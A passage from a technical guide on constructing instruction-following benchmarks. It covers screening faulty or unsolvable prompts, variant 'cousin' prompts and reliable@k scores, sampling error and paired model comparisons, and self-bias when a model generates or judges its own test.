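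*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's performance to decide when a conversation ends, rather than an arbitrary limit such as fifty messages. Its test, EvolIF, tracks topics, each topic's constraints, and the details of each constraint. At every turn, a program may continue the topic, start a new one or return to an old one. It may also add, remove or change constraints. A user might ask for 120 to 150 words about the puncture, cut the limit to 100, move on to a birthday cake, and then return to the puncture and allow commas. A language model writes each message, and checkers confirm that it conveys the intended topic and constraints.

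To avoid contradictions, Jia and colleagues sort the constraints into 12 groups, each containing constraints that can't be combined, such as different length limits, and use at most one from each group per topic. This is easy to implement and prevents the most obvious conflicts, but constraints from different groups can still conflict. For example, a very short length limit can conflict with a long list of required words.

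A conversation ends after three failed replies in a row, to simulate a user losing patience. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every constraint in 14.1 of them. Of its about five failed turns, three were normally the ones that ended the conversation. Gemini 3.0 Pro lasted 16.4 turns, and Mistral Large 3 lasted the fewest, at 7.9. After a failed reply, even GPT-5 recovered on the next turn only 29% of the time.

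This design keeps a test useful for longer, because a better model gets a longer conversation. It also makes results by turn harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues report that many conversations end around turns 4 and 11, and see these as points where models can no longer keep track of everything. But the early cluster is partly a result of the rule, since no conversation can end before its third reply. After that, each turn includes only the conversations that have gone well enough to continue. To measure the effect of length itself, it is better to let every conversation run to the same point, as SEQUOR does, and to use the patience rule for comparing models.

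## Removing faulty prompts before the test is run

A pipeline that draws constraints at random and has a model reword them will produce some faulty prompts. These can unfairly lower a good model's score or give every model points it hasn't earned, and no single check catches every kind of fault.

### Five faults in one prompt

The puncture prompt asks for advice in 120 to 150 words, with "valve" exactly 2 times and no commas. One small change is enough to spoil it:

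| Fault | Change to the puncture prompt | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory constraints | add "First repeat my message word for word" | the message contains a comma, so no response can pass |
| A constraint that defeats the request | replace the constraints with "Reply only with yes, no or maybe" | a one-word reply passes, and the tyre stays flat |
| A parameter lost in rewriting | "120 to 150 words" becomes "about 150 words" | a sensible answer of 155 words fails |
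| A verifier that no longer matches the wording | "exactly 2 times" becomes "at least 2 times" | an answer with three uses of "valve" fails |
| A constraint that almost any response meets | add "Don't use the word 'parliament'" | every model gets the point |

People had checked every IFEval prompt by hand, but such faults remained. Dong and colleagues, the team that varied those prompts, later listed 49 of the 541 (9%) for revision. Six combined incompatible constraints, such as repeating a request that contains commas without using any commas. Five contradicted their verifiers. For example, one asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but its verifier accepted only replies with fewer than six. Three required a reply in one language but also words from another, such as a joke told only in Swahili that had to include "thursday" and "amalgamation". The largest group, 29 prompts, asked for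 all capitals or all lower case without mentioning that the verifier also checks for English. Few models would fail these by replying in another language, so the 9% overstates how much the faults matter.

### Checks that need only a program

The easiest remedy is a compatibility table listing the constraint types that must not appear together. IFEval's 25 types make 300 pairs, few enough for one person to check, while IFBench's 58 types make 1,653.

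A table of pairs still misses some conflicts. Suppose the puncture answer must have 120 to 150 words, at most 5 sentences, and at most 20 words in any sentence. Any two of these constraints are compatible, but all three together allow no more than 100 words. A program can catch this conflict by doing the arithmetic on the values it has drawn. Conflicts between a constraint and the request itself are harder to catch. For example, a ban on commas is workable for advice about a tyre but makes it impossible to fulfil a request for a comma-separated list of spare parts.

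MOSAIC shows how quickly conflicts accumulate in long lists of constraints. Purpura and colleagues use a pool of 21 constraints, one of which requires a reply in JSON and another a special marker at the very start of the content. Placing the marker before the JSON makes the JSON invalid, although the marker could arguably go inside it. The pool also includes the awkward pair from the previous section, paragraphs and dashed lists. A list of 20 constraints leaves out only one of the 21, so it always includes at least one of these pairs in full.

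LIFT-Bench allows at most one language per section but has no global check for conflicts, so other clashes can get through. In the sample task in *LIFT*, one section must be in German and contain the word "tournament" at least three times. The German word is "Turnier", so the writer has to work in the English word. That is possible, but it is the same kind of clash that Dong and colleagues repaired in the Swahili joke.

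A second program can guard the rewriting step. The one that Xu and colleagues use discards a task if any number or quoted phrase has changed or disappeared. They run the same check when the simulated user adapts a later message to the assistant's reply, but if it fails there, they keep the unadapted message instead of discarding the task. Applied to the puncture prompt, the rule gives these results:

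| Rewrite | Program's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| all three constraints intact | keep | keep |
| "about 150 words" | discard | discard |
| "valve" exactly twice | discard | keep |
| "valve" at least 2 times | keep | discard |
| ban on commas left out | keep | discard |

The error in the third row only loses a usable prompt, which the pipeline can replace. The errors in the last two rows are worse, because they let a faulty prompt into the test. "No commas" contains neither a number nor a quoted phrase, so the program has nothing to look for. Some IFBench constraints also contain neither, including the rule that each sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one. A builder can fix most of this problem by listing the words that must remain in the prompt for each constraint type, such as "exactly" or "comma".

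Checking a prompt for a list of required words doesn't ensure that it makes sense. One ComplexIF conversation opens with a request for a poem containing three quoted words, each followed by the phrase "an unquoted explanation of that quoted word". The rewriting model kept every quoted word but apparently mistook the rule about explaining them for part of the poem's content.

### A model that reads the verifier's code

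Catching "at least 2 times" requires comparing the meaning of the prompt with what the verifier does. Dong and colleagues had to do this for thousands of prompts when they built IFEval++, which adds nine altered versions of each IFEval prompt. They gave GPT-5-mini the prompt, the values passed to the verifier and the verifier's source code. The model was to approve a prompt only if it met three conditions:

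1. The prompt explicitly requires whatever the values specify. A stricter or looser requirement doesn't count.
2. A response in the format that the prompt asks for can pass the code.
3. Nothing else in the prompt, including the task, contradicts the constraints that the code checks.

The instructions also told the model to be harsh and to reject when in doubt. The first condition covers both "about 150 words" and "at least 2 times", and the third covers clashes such as a request for a comma-separated list. None of the three covers the ban on "parliament", because the ban is clear and consistent even though it is useless.

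To test the checker, Dong and colleagues had a model put deliberate faults into 900 prompts. The checker flagged 898 of them, but the researchers had refined its instructions on these same prompts. A later test on 3,000 new faulty prompts is better evidence, and the checker flagged 2,997 of those. Both results may still overstate how well it catches accidental faults. These often involve only one word, while a model told to insert a fault will probably insert an obvious one.

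False alarms matter too, because a checker that rejected everything would have caught all 3,000. Dong and colleagues report 90.0% precision on IFEval's 541 original prompts. Precision normally means the share of flagged prompts that are faulty, but here it seems to mean the share of prompts that the checker accepted. On that reading, it flagged about 54. Many of those were flawed or ambiguous, and some account for the revisions described above. The checker wrongly flagged between 1% of the 492 sound prompts, if all 49 revised prompts were among the 54, and 11%, if none were.

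Even 11% would be tolerable for a pipeline that can easily write replacements. It would be a bigger problem if the checker rejected complicated prompts more often than simple ones, because that would make the test easier. Comparing the mix of constraint types before and after filtering would show whether this happens.

Human review is the slowest check. At two minutes each, 500 prompts take one person about 17 hours, and IFEval's history shows that a single reading misses faults. It makes sense for reviewers to focus on what the automatic checks do badly, mainly judging whether a response could meet the constraints and still help the user. Even the automated pipeline behind IFEval++ needed what Dong and colleagues call "substantial, though undocumented, manual effort" to monitor its quality.

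Constraints that almost any response meets can be found automatically, by giving a few models the request without the constraint and running the verifier on their responses. If nearly all the responses pass, the constraint adds nothing to the test. LIFT-Bench produces fewer such constraints because even the words it bans are ones that a model suggested for the topic. For the puncture request, it might ban "glue", a word that a response would otherwise be likely to use.

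### Requiring proof that a prompt can be solved

These checks look for reasons a prompt might be impossible to follow. ComplexIF's solvability filter instead keeps a prompt only if a strong model produces at least one fully compliant response in up to eight attempts.

Let p be the probability that one attempt passes. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and eight independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The task therefore survives with probability

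1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one attempt passes (p) | Chance that the task survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% |

If the verifier is accurate, the filter removes every impossible prompt. It also removes two thirds of the valid prompts that the model solves once in twenty attempts on average, because it can't distinguish them from impossible ones. Keeping 95% of those hard prompts would require 59 attempts at each.

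Several other faults get through the filter. A model that receives "at least 2 times" will sometimes use "valve" exactly twice, and one success is enough to keep the prompt. "Reply only with yes, no or maybe" is easy to satisfy, so it passes too. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues still removed 71 tasks after the filter because they contained one of four unsuitable constraint types. One type requires the response to be exactly the text between two character positions in an earlier request, so a response can pass only by ignoring the conversation.

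Passing the solvability filter also means little when the verifier is as lenient as LIFT-Bench's judge, which accepted 58% of the bad responses in *LIFT*'s test. If a judge made such errors independently, at least one of eight responses would pass an impossible criterion 99.9% of the time. Real errors probably repeat across attempts, which would lower that figure. Still, the filter protects the rubric half of ComplexIF, where a judge decides most of the criteria, much less well than the half that programs check.

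### Hard prompts and the model that filters them

The filter removes prompts that one model tends to fail, so it limits how hard the test can be for that model in particular. Suppose models A and B are equally able but tend to fail different prompts. Each model has a 1% chance of passing any given prompt in one third of the test, a 5% chance in another third and a 30% chance in the rest, and the prompts that are hard for A are no harder than average for B. Both would score 12% on the unfiltered test. Filtering 300 prompts with A leaves about 136, most of them from the third that is easiest for A. A then scores 22% on average, while B still scores 12%.

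Real models tend to struggle with the same prompts, so the actual advantage should be smaller. ComplexIF contains a hint that the choice of filtering model matters. GPT-5.4 generated and filtered 1,010 of its program-checked tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 the other 235. Almost every model scored higher on the Opus tasks, by up to 12.0 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 2.8 points lower. The filter may not be the whole explanation, because each generator also wrote the assistant's earlier replies. GPT-5.4 is not among the 14 models that Xu and colleagues compare, which is a sensible precaution, since a model that isn't in the ranking can't gain from having filtered the test. (A later section looks at measured advantages of this kind.)

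The limit on difficulty can be loose in practice. It requires only one success in eight, so a test built this way can still be very hard. While Xu and colleagues were building the test, a generator solved even the 421 ComplexIF tasks that none of the 14 models could solve.

Using several models to filter helps most with prompts that only one of them finds hard. This table compares the options for two kinds of valid prompt:

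| Filter | Both models pass 5% of attempts | A passes 1%, B passes 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, 8 attempts | 34% survive | 8% survive |
| A alone, 16 attempts | 56% | 15% |
| A and B, 4 attempts each | 34% | 77% |
| A and B, 8 attempts each | 56% | 95% |

Splitting the same eight attempts between two models requires no extra responses and saves most of the prompts in the last column from removal. It doesn't help with prompts that are hard for both models, which are the ones a test needs as models improve. More attempts recover some of these prompts. Letting the model revise a failed response after telling it which constraint it broke might also recover some, since a compliant response proves that the prompt is solvable regardless of how the model produced it.

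For the rest, someone has to read a random sample of the rejected prompts. Suppose the filter rejects 400 prompts, and a reviewer reads 60 and judges 45 valid. Then about 300 of the rejects are probably valid, and the filter has mostly removed hard prompts rather than faulty ones. The reviewer can settle a doubtful case by writing a response that passes, which might take ten minutes for the puncture prompt. If nearly all the sampled prompts contain contradictions, the filter is working and the builder can leave the rejects out of the test.

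Any change to the verifiers requires repeating the filter, or at least rechecking the stored successful responses with the new verifiers. Xu and colleagues kept the three tasks that an update to their checker had broken and counted them as failures for every model.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Some faulty prompts will get through, and a builder can estimate how many by checking a sample of the finished test:

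1. Draw the sample at random after all filtering. Prompts that every model fails also deserve a look, but they would inflate the estimate, so keep them separate.
2. Give two people each prompt together with its verifier's rules and values. They decide independently whether the prompt has any of the five faults.
3. Have them discuss the prompts that either one flagged, and count the confirmed faults.
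4. Calculate the fault rate and its confidence interval.

If the reviewers confirm x faults in n prompts, the estimated fault rate is f = x / n. The usual formula for a margin of error works badly when f is close to zero, so the Wilson interval is a better choice. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Suppose a test has 500 prompts and reviewers find 6 faulty ones in a sample of 150. The estimated fault rate is 4%, with an interval from 1.8% to 8.5%, or between 9 and 42 faulty prompts in the whole test. Removing the six leaves about 14 faulty prompts among the 350 unread ones. Even if the reviewers found no faults in the sample, the upper limit on the fault rate would be 2.5%. Doubling the sample to 300 and finding 12 faults would narrow the interval to between 2.3% and 6.9%. For a test of this size, reading all 500 prompts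 may be a better use of the reviewers' time.

The two independent readings also give a rough estimate of how many faults the reviewers missed. If one reviewer found 5 faults and the other found 4, with 3 in common, they found 6 between them, and the estimated total is 5 × 4 / 3, or about 6.7. They may therefore have missed one. This estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to notice. Since both reviewers will spot the obvious ones, the true total is probably higher.

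The acceptable rate of faulty prompts depends on how well models score. A rate of 4% hardly matters when the best model passes half the prompts. On a test like IFEval, where GPT-5 fails about 4% of prompts, faulty prompts could account for all of its failures, and small differences between the leading models would mean very little.

Faults also tend to share a cause, as with the 29 IFEval prompts that didn't mention English. This makes the interval too narrow, because its calculation assumes that faults occur independently. It also makes repairs easier. When the sample contains a fault, the builder should search the whole test for prompts with the same constraint type and wording, fix or remove them all, and then draw a fresh sample for the estimate.

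## Varying each prompt and deciding how many are needed

Even if none of its prompts are faulty, a test can give misleading results if each request is worded in only one way or there are too few requests. Adding versions of each prompt shows whether a model is consistent, and adding new requests makes its score more precise.

### Why one pass is weak evidence

In the template experiment by Dong and colleagues, which used 10,944 word-limit prompts, Qwen3-8B in many cases met "at most 600 words" but failed "at most 610". The second limit is looser, so the failures can't mean that the constraint got harder. Changing the number led the model to write a different response, which happened to be too long. A test with only the 600-word prompt would have recorded a pass and a test with only the 610-word prompt a failure, and neither result would show how well the model keeps to word limits. Results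 were least stable for prompts using "around", and the larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too.

### Three ways to vary a prompt

*Cousin prompts* have similar intent but differ in wording, an added condition or a parameter. Dong and colleagues had a language model write three kinds for IFEval++, shown here for the puncture prompt:

| Kind | Example | What the verifiers check |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Please answer in 120 to 150 words, use the word 'valve' exactly 2 times and don't use any commas." | 120, 150, "valve", 2, no commas |
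| Rephrasing | "Keep your reply between 120 and 150 words and free of commas, with exactly 2 uses of 'valve'." | the same |
| Added distractor | the original plus "Put each step on its own line." | the same, so nothing checks the new condition |
| Changed parameter | "130 to 160 words" and "exactly 3 times" | 130, 160, "valve", 3, no commas |

When a prompt has no parameter to change, the model changes the task instead. For example, if the puncture prompt only banned commas, the model might change the task to oiling a chain.

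IFEval++ has three cousins of each kind for every IFEval prompt. With the originals, that makes 541 groups of ten, or 5,410 prompts.

Only rephrasing isolates the effect of wording. Adding a distractor gives the model more to plan, and the model may handle a new parameter less well, so it makes sense to report results for the three kinds of variation separately.

### Passing every version

For a group of k cousins, let vⱼ be 1 if the response to version j meets every constraint and 0 if it doesn't. The group's *reliable@k* is

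v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ,

and a model's score is the average over all groups. A model that passes nine of the ten puncture prompts gets 0 for that group. With k = 1, the measure is the ordinary task-level pass rate. Adding a version can only lower the score, so some drop is inevitable, and only its size is informative.

Running one prompt ten times measures something else, namely whether the random choices a model makes while writing affect the result. The share of prompts that a model passes in all ten runs is its *pass^10*. Dong and colleagues measured both for four models:

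| Model | IFEval, one run | Same prompt, ten runs | Ten cousins, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

The repeated runs used a temperature of 1, which allows plenty of random variation. For the cousins, the models always chose the most likely next token, which removes most of that variation. The cousins still caused more failures than the repeated runs, so random sampling can't explain the extra ones.

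### Results for 46 models

GPT-5 was the most reliable of the 46 models that Dong and colleagues tested. It fell from 95.9% on IFEval to 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 54.7% of its score and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, lost 61.8%. This table shows how three models did on the original prompt together with three cousins of one kind:

| | Original only | With rephrasings | With distractors | With changed parameters or tasks | All ten |
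|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

Rephrasing did the least damage and distractors the most, though changed parameters were nearly as harmful for the two open models.

Some models ranked differently on IFEval and reliable@10. Gemma 3 27B, for example, rose from 17th of the 26 open models to seventh. The change in rank looks larger than it is, because the models in second to eighth place on reliable@10 are within 2.2 points of each other. It is safer to conclude that Gemma's disadvantage shrank. A model that scored 91.3% on IFEval, seven points above Gemma, led it by only 1.6 points on reliable@10.

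The type of constraint mattered a great deal. Averaged over six strong models, groups that asked for a title had a pass rate of 99.1% on single prompts and 96.0% on all ten versions. For replies entirely in capitals, the figures were 79.7% and 38.7%. The puncture prompt's constraints lie in between, at 97.9% and 86.6% for the comma ban, 93.1% and 68.0% for keyword counts, and 89.7% and 63.3% for word counts. (Dong and colleagues label the first figure in each pair as accuracy on IFEval, but the values only fit an average over all ten versions.)

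### What made models more consistent

The most effective remedy was to generate several responses to each prompt and keep one that passed. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model, and the gains levelled off at around 12 attempts. These results are close to a best case because the experiment assumed a selector that recognises a compliant response, which is easy to build for a word limit but much harder for tone.

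Training on more cousin prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B from 34.8% to above 45%, while training on general instructions slightly lowered its score. The cousins used for training also came from IFEval's prompts, and Dong and colleagues removed only exact matches with the test. The model had therefore been trained on close variants of the test prompts, so the gain may not carry over to other requests.

More reasoning usually improved reliability, particularly for GPT-5-mini, but reduced it for Qwen3-32B. A system prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions did not help, and some persona prompts lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%.

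Predicting failures in advance worked less well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two Qwen models' stated confidence scored at most 0.55. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity reached 0.76, which is still too low to rely on.

### Newer models

Two studies from late 2026 vary prompts for newer models, though neither uses IFEval++. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, kept the request, the target and the verifier fixed and changed only how the prompt stated the constraint. They used 100 short requests, with three responses to each wording. Here N is 5, 8, 10 or 12, and the results are averages over 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

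| Wording | Responses with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.2% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words." | 36.9% |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words." | 34.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 27.9% |
| "Use no word count except N." | 18.7% |

People didn't find the second wording ambiguous. All five annotators took it to require exactly N words, as they did the first.

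Few users would write "Use no word count except 8", so the last row is close to a worst case. But scores also differed between natural wordings. In a comparison of nine models, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 36.7%, while "Answer using exactly N words" scored 54.9%.

These effects are much larger than the effect of rephrasing in IFEval++, probably because an exact count allows no variation. A response to "at least 400 words" can vary by a hundred words and still pass. When Zhan and colleagues asked for 8 to 12 words instead, the "avoid" wording lowered the pass rate only from 89.4% to 80.6%. They also ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off, and reasoning might well reduce its sensitivity to wording.

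The puncture prompt's rule about "valve" resembles another tested constraint, using a keyword exactly once. The "avoid" wording of that constraint cut the average from 77.4% to 44.3%, mostly because models left the word out. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly changed, while GPT-4o mini fell from 70.3% to 9.3%. But on a test of valid JSON, negative wording raised the average from 13.1% to 20.6%, although GPT-4o mini accounts for the whole increase.

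Wording can also change which model comes first. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 80.7% under the plain wording but came fifth with 24.0% under "Use no word count except N". That change of wording reversed the order of 24.1% of the pairs of models. Some of these reversals are noise. When Zhan and colleagues ran the plain wording twice, 5 of the 55 pairs (9%) changed order between the runs. The most disruptive wording reversed clearly more pairs than that, but "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" reversed fewer (7.4%).

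Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested still newer models with 136 families of four similar prompts. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in each of four runs, for 16 correct responses in total. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single responses right and passed 92.4% of families, while Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% of responses right and passed 73.7% of families. Only 13 of the families concern constraints on the response, and more than half of the 136 involve images, which caused most of the errors. The researchers also kept only prompts that at least one of an earlier set of models had failed. The results therefore show that inconsistency persists in the newest models, but they don't provide an estimate for ordinary instruction following.

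### Whether failures cluster

GPT-5's drop to 78.4% might look like a sign that small changes confuse it. But even a model that failed prompts purely at random would rarely pass ten in a row. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each version, independently of the others, it would pass all ten in

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66%

of the groups. It actually passed about 78%, so its failures seem to cluster in certain groups. A failure rate of 4.1% means 0.41 failures per group of ten on average. Independent failures would affect 34% of the groups, with 1.2 failures in each. GPT-5 failed at least once in only 21.6% of the groups, which works out at 1.9 failures in each of those.

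Clustering is expected if some requests or constraints are hard for GPT-5 in any wording. A faulty verifier would also cause clustering, because all ten versions in a group share the same verifier.

The calculation assumes that the cousins are as easy as the originals. If GPT-5 passed 97.6% of all versions and its failures were independent, its reliable@10 would be 78.4%. But the cousins seem to be harder, since adding up GPT-5's failures by constraint type suggests that it passed roughly 95% of all versions. At that pass rate, independent failures would give a reliable@10 of about 60%, so the clustering is probably somewhat stronger than the first calculation suggests.

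Weaker models show much more clustering. If Qwen3-0.6B's results on the ten versions were independent, it would pass all ten in 0.58¹⁰, or 0.4%, of the groups, but it did so in 22.2%. Its score mostly reflects requests it can handle in any form.

Kelly and colleagues also compared their results with what they would expect if a model's failures on the prompts in a family were independent. For their 12 best models, the share of families solved every time was only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points higher than independence would give, and the correlation between prompts in a family was 0.09 to 0.20. When one of these models failed in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four prompts. So for strong models, failure on one version only weakly predicts failure on the others, which is a good reason to test several.

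### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the prompts that its builder could have written, and a different selection would give a slightly different score. For n independent prompts and a pass rate p, the 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Test | Pass rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 541 prompts, like IFEval | 95% | ±1.8 points |
| 300 prompts, like IFBench | 50% | ±5.7 points |
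| 1,000 prompts | 50% | ±3.1 points |

By this measure, differences of a few tenths of a point at the top of IFEval's leaderboard are meaningless. The margin is wider for reliable@10 on IFEval++ than for IFEval itself. Each group gives one result, so there are still 541 results, and GPT-5's 78.4% has a margin of ±3.5 points.

Results on cousins are correlated, like those on the near-copies in the section on generating requests, so the average over all 5,410 prompts is less precise than an average over 5,410 independent results. To find the effective number of prompts, the builder again has to divide 5,410 by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, for groups of m versions with correlation ρ.

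For GPT-5, a correlation of about 0.17 reproduces the 78.4%, if the groups' pass probabilities follow a beta distribution (a flexible way to describe how they vary) with an average of 95.9%. The design effect is then 1 + 9 × 0.17, or about 2.5:

| Prompts | Independent prompts they are worth | Margin at a 95.9% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 541 requests, one version each | 541 | ±1.7 points |
| 541 requests, ten versions each | about 2,150 | ±0.8 points |
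| 5,410 requests, one version each | 5,410 | ±0.5 points |

Ten cousin prompts therefore provide about as much information as four independent prompts for GPT-5. The same calculation for Qwen3-0.6B gives a correlation of about 0.47, so ten cousins provide only as much information as two independent prompts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports the same effect in other tests. MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same adjustment tripled the standard error.

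A builder can get the margin right without estimating the correlation. If the groups are of equal size, the builder can average the results within each group and treat the 541 averages as the data. Another method is to draw random samples of the groups many times and measure how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this method for paraphrased questions, and draws whole questions rather than individual paraphrases because paraphrases of the same question aren't independent.

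Running each prompt several times also reduces error. In an example by Miller where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, a second run cuts the variance by a third. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. The average of the runs should count as one result per prompt, for the same reason that related prompts count as one group.

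### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Two models that take the same test tend to find the same prompts hard, and a comparison can take advantage of this. Suppose models A and B answer 500 independent prompts:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 380 | 45 |
| A fails | 25 | 50 |

A passes 85% and B passes 81%. Treating these as two unrelated scores gives a difference of 4 points with a margin of ±4.7, which could easily be chance. But the 430 prompts on which the models agree reveal nothing about which is better. A *paired comparison* works with the difference on each prompt. If b is the number of prompts that only A passes and c the number that only B passes, the standard error of the difference is

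√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With b = 45, c = 25 and n = 500, the standard error is 1.66 points, so the margin is ±3.3 points and A's lead is unlikely to be chance. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever two models have answered the same questions, since they add precision without requiring more questions. For cousin prompts, the builder first averages each model's results within a group and then compares the averages. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides both paired and clustered calculations.

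The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest gap worth detecting, δ, and on q, the share of prompts that exactly one of the two models passes. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula becomes, for a single pass-or-fail response per prompt,

n = 7.85 × (q − δ²) / δ².

| Gap between the models | Only one model passes 15% of prompts | Only one model passes 30% of prompts |
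|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 110 | 228 |
| 5 points | 463 | 934 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,608 |
| 2 points | 2,935 | 5,879 |

A small pilot with two models gives a rough value for q. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many prompts, so a test of a few hundred prompts can distinguish a strong model from a mediocre one but not the two best models from each other.

If the aim is to rank models, the budget is better spent on new requests than on cousins. A test can still measure consistency by including cousins for only a random sample of its requests. With 1,300 requests and nine cousins for each of 200 of them, it would have 3,100 prompts instead of 13,000, and would estimate a reliable@10 near 78% to within about six points.

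## Checking whether the test favours the model that wrote it

A model that wrote, filtered or judged a test may score higher on it than its ability warrants. This advantage, called *self-bias*, matters whenever the model that generated the test is also ranked on it. That happens often, because test builders want the strongest available model both to generate the test and to include in the ranking.

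### Five ways a generator can gain

| Source of the advantage | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | the generator writes mostly about software, which it handles well | a program draws the topics |
| Phrasing | it words a limit in the way that it follows most reliably | another model rewords the prompts |
| Reference answers | it records a wrong answer as correct, then gives the same answer when tested | people or other models check the answers |
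| Filtering | it discards valid prompts that it can't solve | several models do the filtering |
| Judging | it passes its own responses too easily | an unrelated model judges |

Published studies have measured the effects of writing and judging. Less is known about the effect of filtering, but the calculation in the section on faulty prompts shows that it could be large.

### Measuring self-bias in question-and-answer tests

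Generated tests differ in difficulty, so a model's raw score on its own test reveals little. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide it by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. If r(M, T) is this relative score for model M on test T, then

self-bias of M = r(M, test written by M) − r(M, test written by people).

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written test, where they also average 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, and its self-bias is 0.10.

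Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each wrote tests with BenchMaker, the attribute-sampling method described earlier. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, these biases equal about 6 and 3.5 percentage points.

Some models did relatively worse on almost every generated test than on the human-written one, probably because their training data included the human-written questions. This distorts the figures for individual models but not the average, because the same seven models served as the reference group. Their relative scores on the human-written test therefore average exactly 1, whatever they had memorised.

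To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues let each model supply only one part of a test at a time. (OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for people when a model's questions needed rewording or labelling.)

| What the tested model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the content of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
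| Only the answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answers. These percentages are shares of the sum of the bias's three parts. That sum exceeds the measured total bias in both subjects, so the parts must overlap. The answers alone produce a bias about 90% as large as the measured total in mathematics and about 95% as large in language understanding.

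A small example shows why answers matter so much. Suppose a question has two plausible options. Model A picks the correct one 90% of the time and model B 40% of the time. If B writes the answer key and then takes the test, it agrees with itself with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%, although its true accuracy is 40%. A agrees with itself 82% of the time. Each agrees with the other's key only 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% of the time. In general, if p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the two models give answer y, average agreement with one's own key exceeds agreement with the other's by

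½ × Σ (p(y) − q(y))²,

which can't be negative. Yuan and colleagues prove this for any number of models.

### Silencer's remedies

Silencer has several generators correct one another:

1. Each generator sees the topics and other attributes that all of them proposed, and merges the best into its own list.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
3. The question's author sees how every generator answered before settling on the correct answer.
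4. A program combines the tests. It gives more weight to a test if the models' scores on it correlate well with their scores on the combined test, and it recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

The mathematics results show which of these matter most. (This experiment drew on a larger set of reference models, so the starting value differs a little from 0.103.)

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-made test |
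|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Also pooled, with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Also pooled, with calculated weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full system raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01. The drop in self-bias probably doesn't explain the whole rise in correlation, because the system also made the answers slightly more accurate and the vocabulary more varied.

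Pooling generators accounts for most of the reduction in self-bias, and calculating weights for them adds little when there are few. With three generators, self-bias was 0.031 with equal weights and 0.030 with calculated weights. With seven, it was 0.008 with equal weights and 0.005 with calculated weights.

### When the same model writes and judges

Translation has no single correct answer, so a person or model has to judge its quality. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied tests in which one model both writes the test and judges the answers. (This is Wenda Xu's team at Google, not the Xu behind ComplexIF.) Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages with relatively little training data: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each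 text judged its translations. The table gives each model's average rank, where lower is better. The averages are below 2 because translations can tie.

| Model translating | Test by Gemini | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
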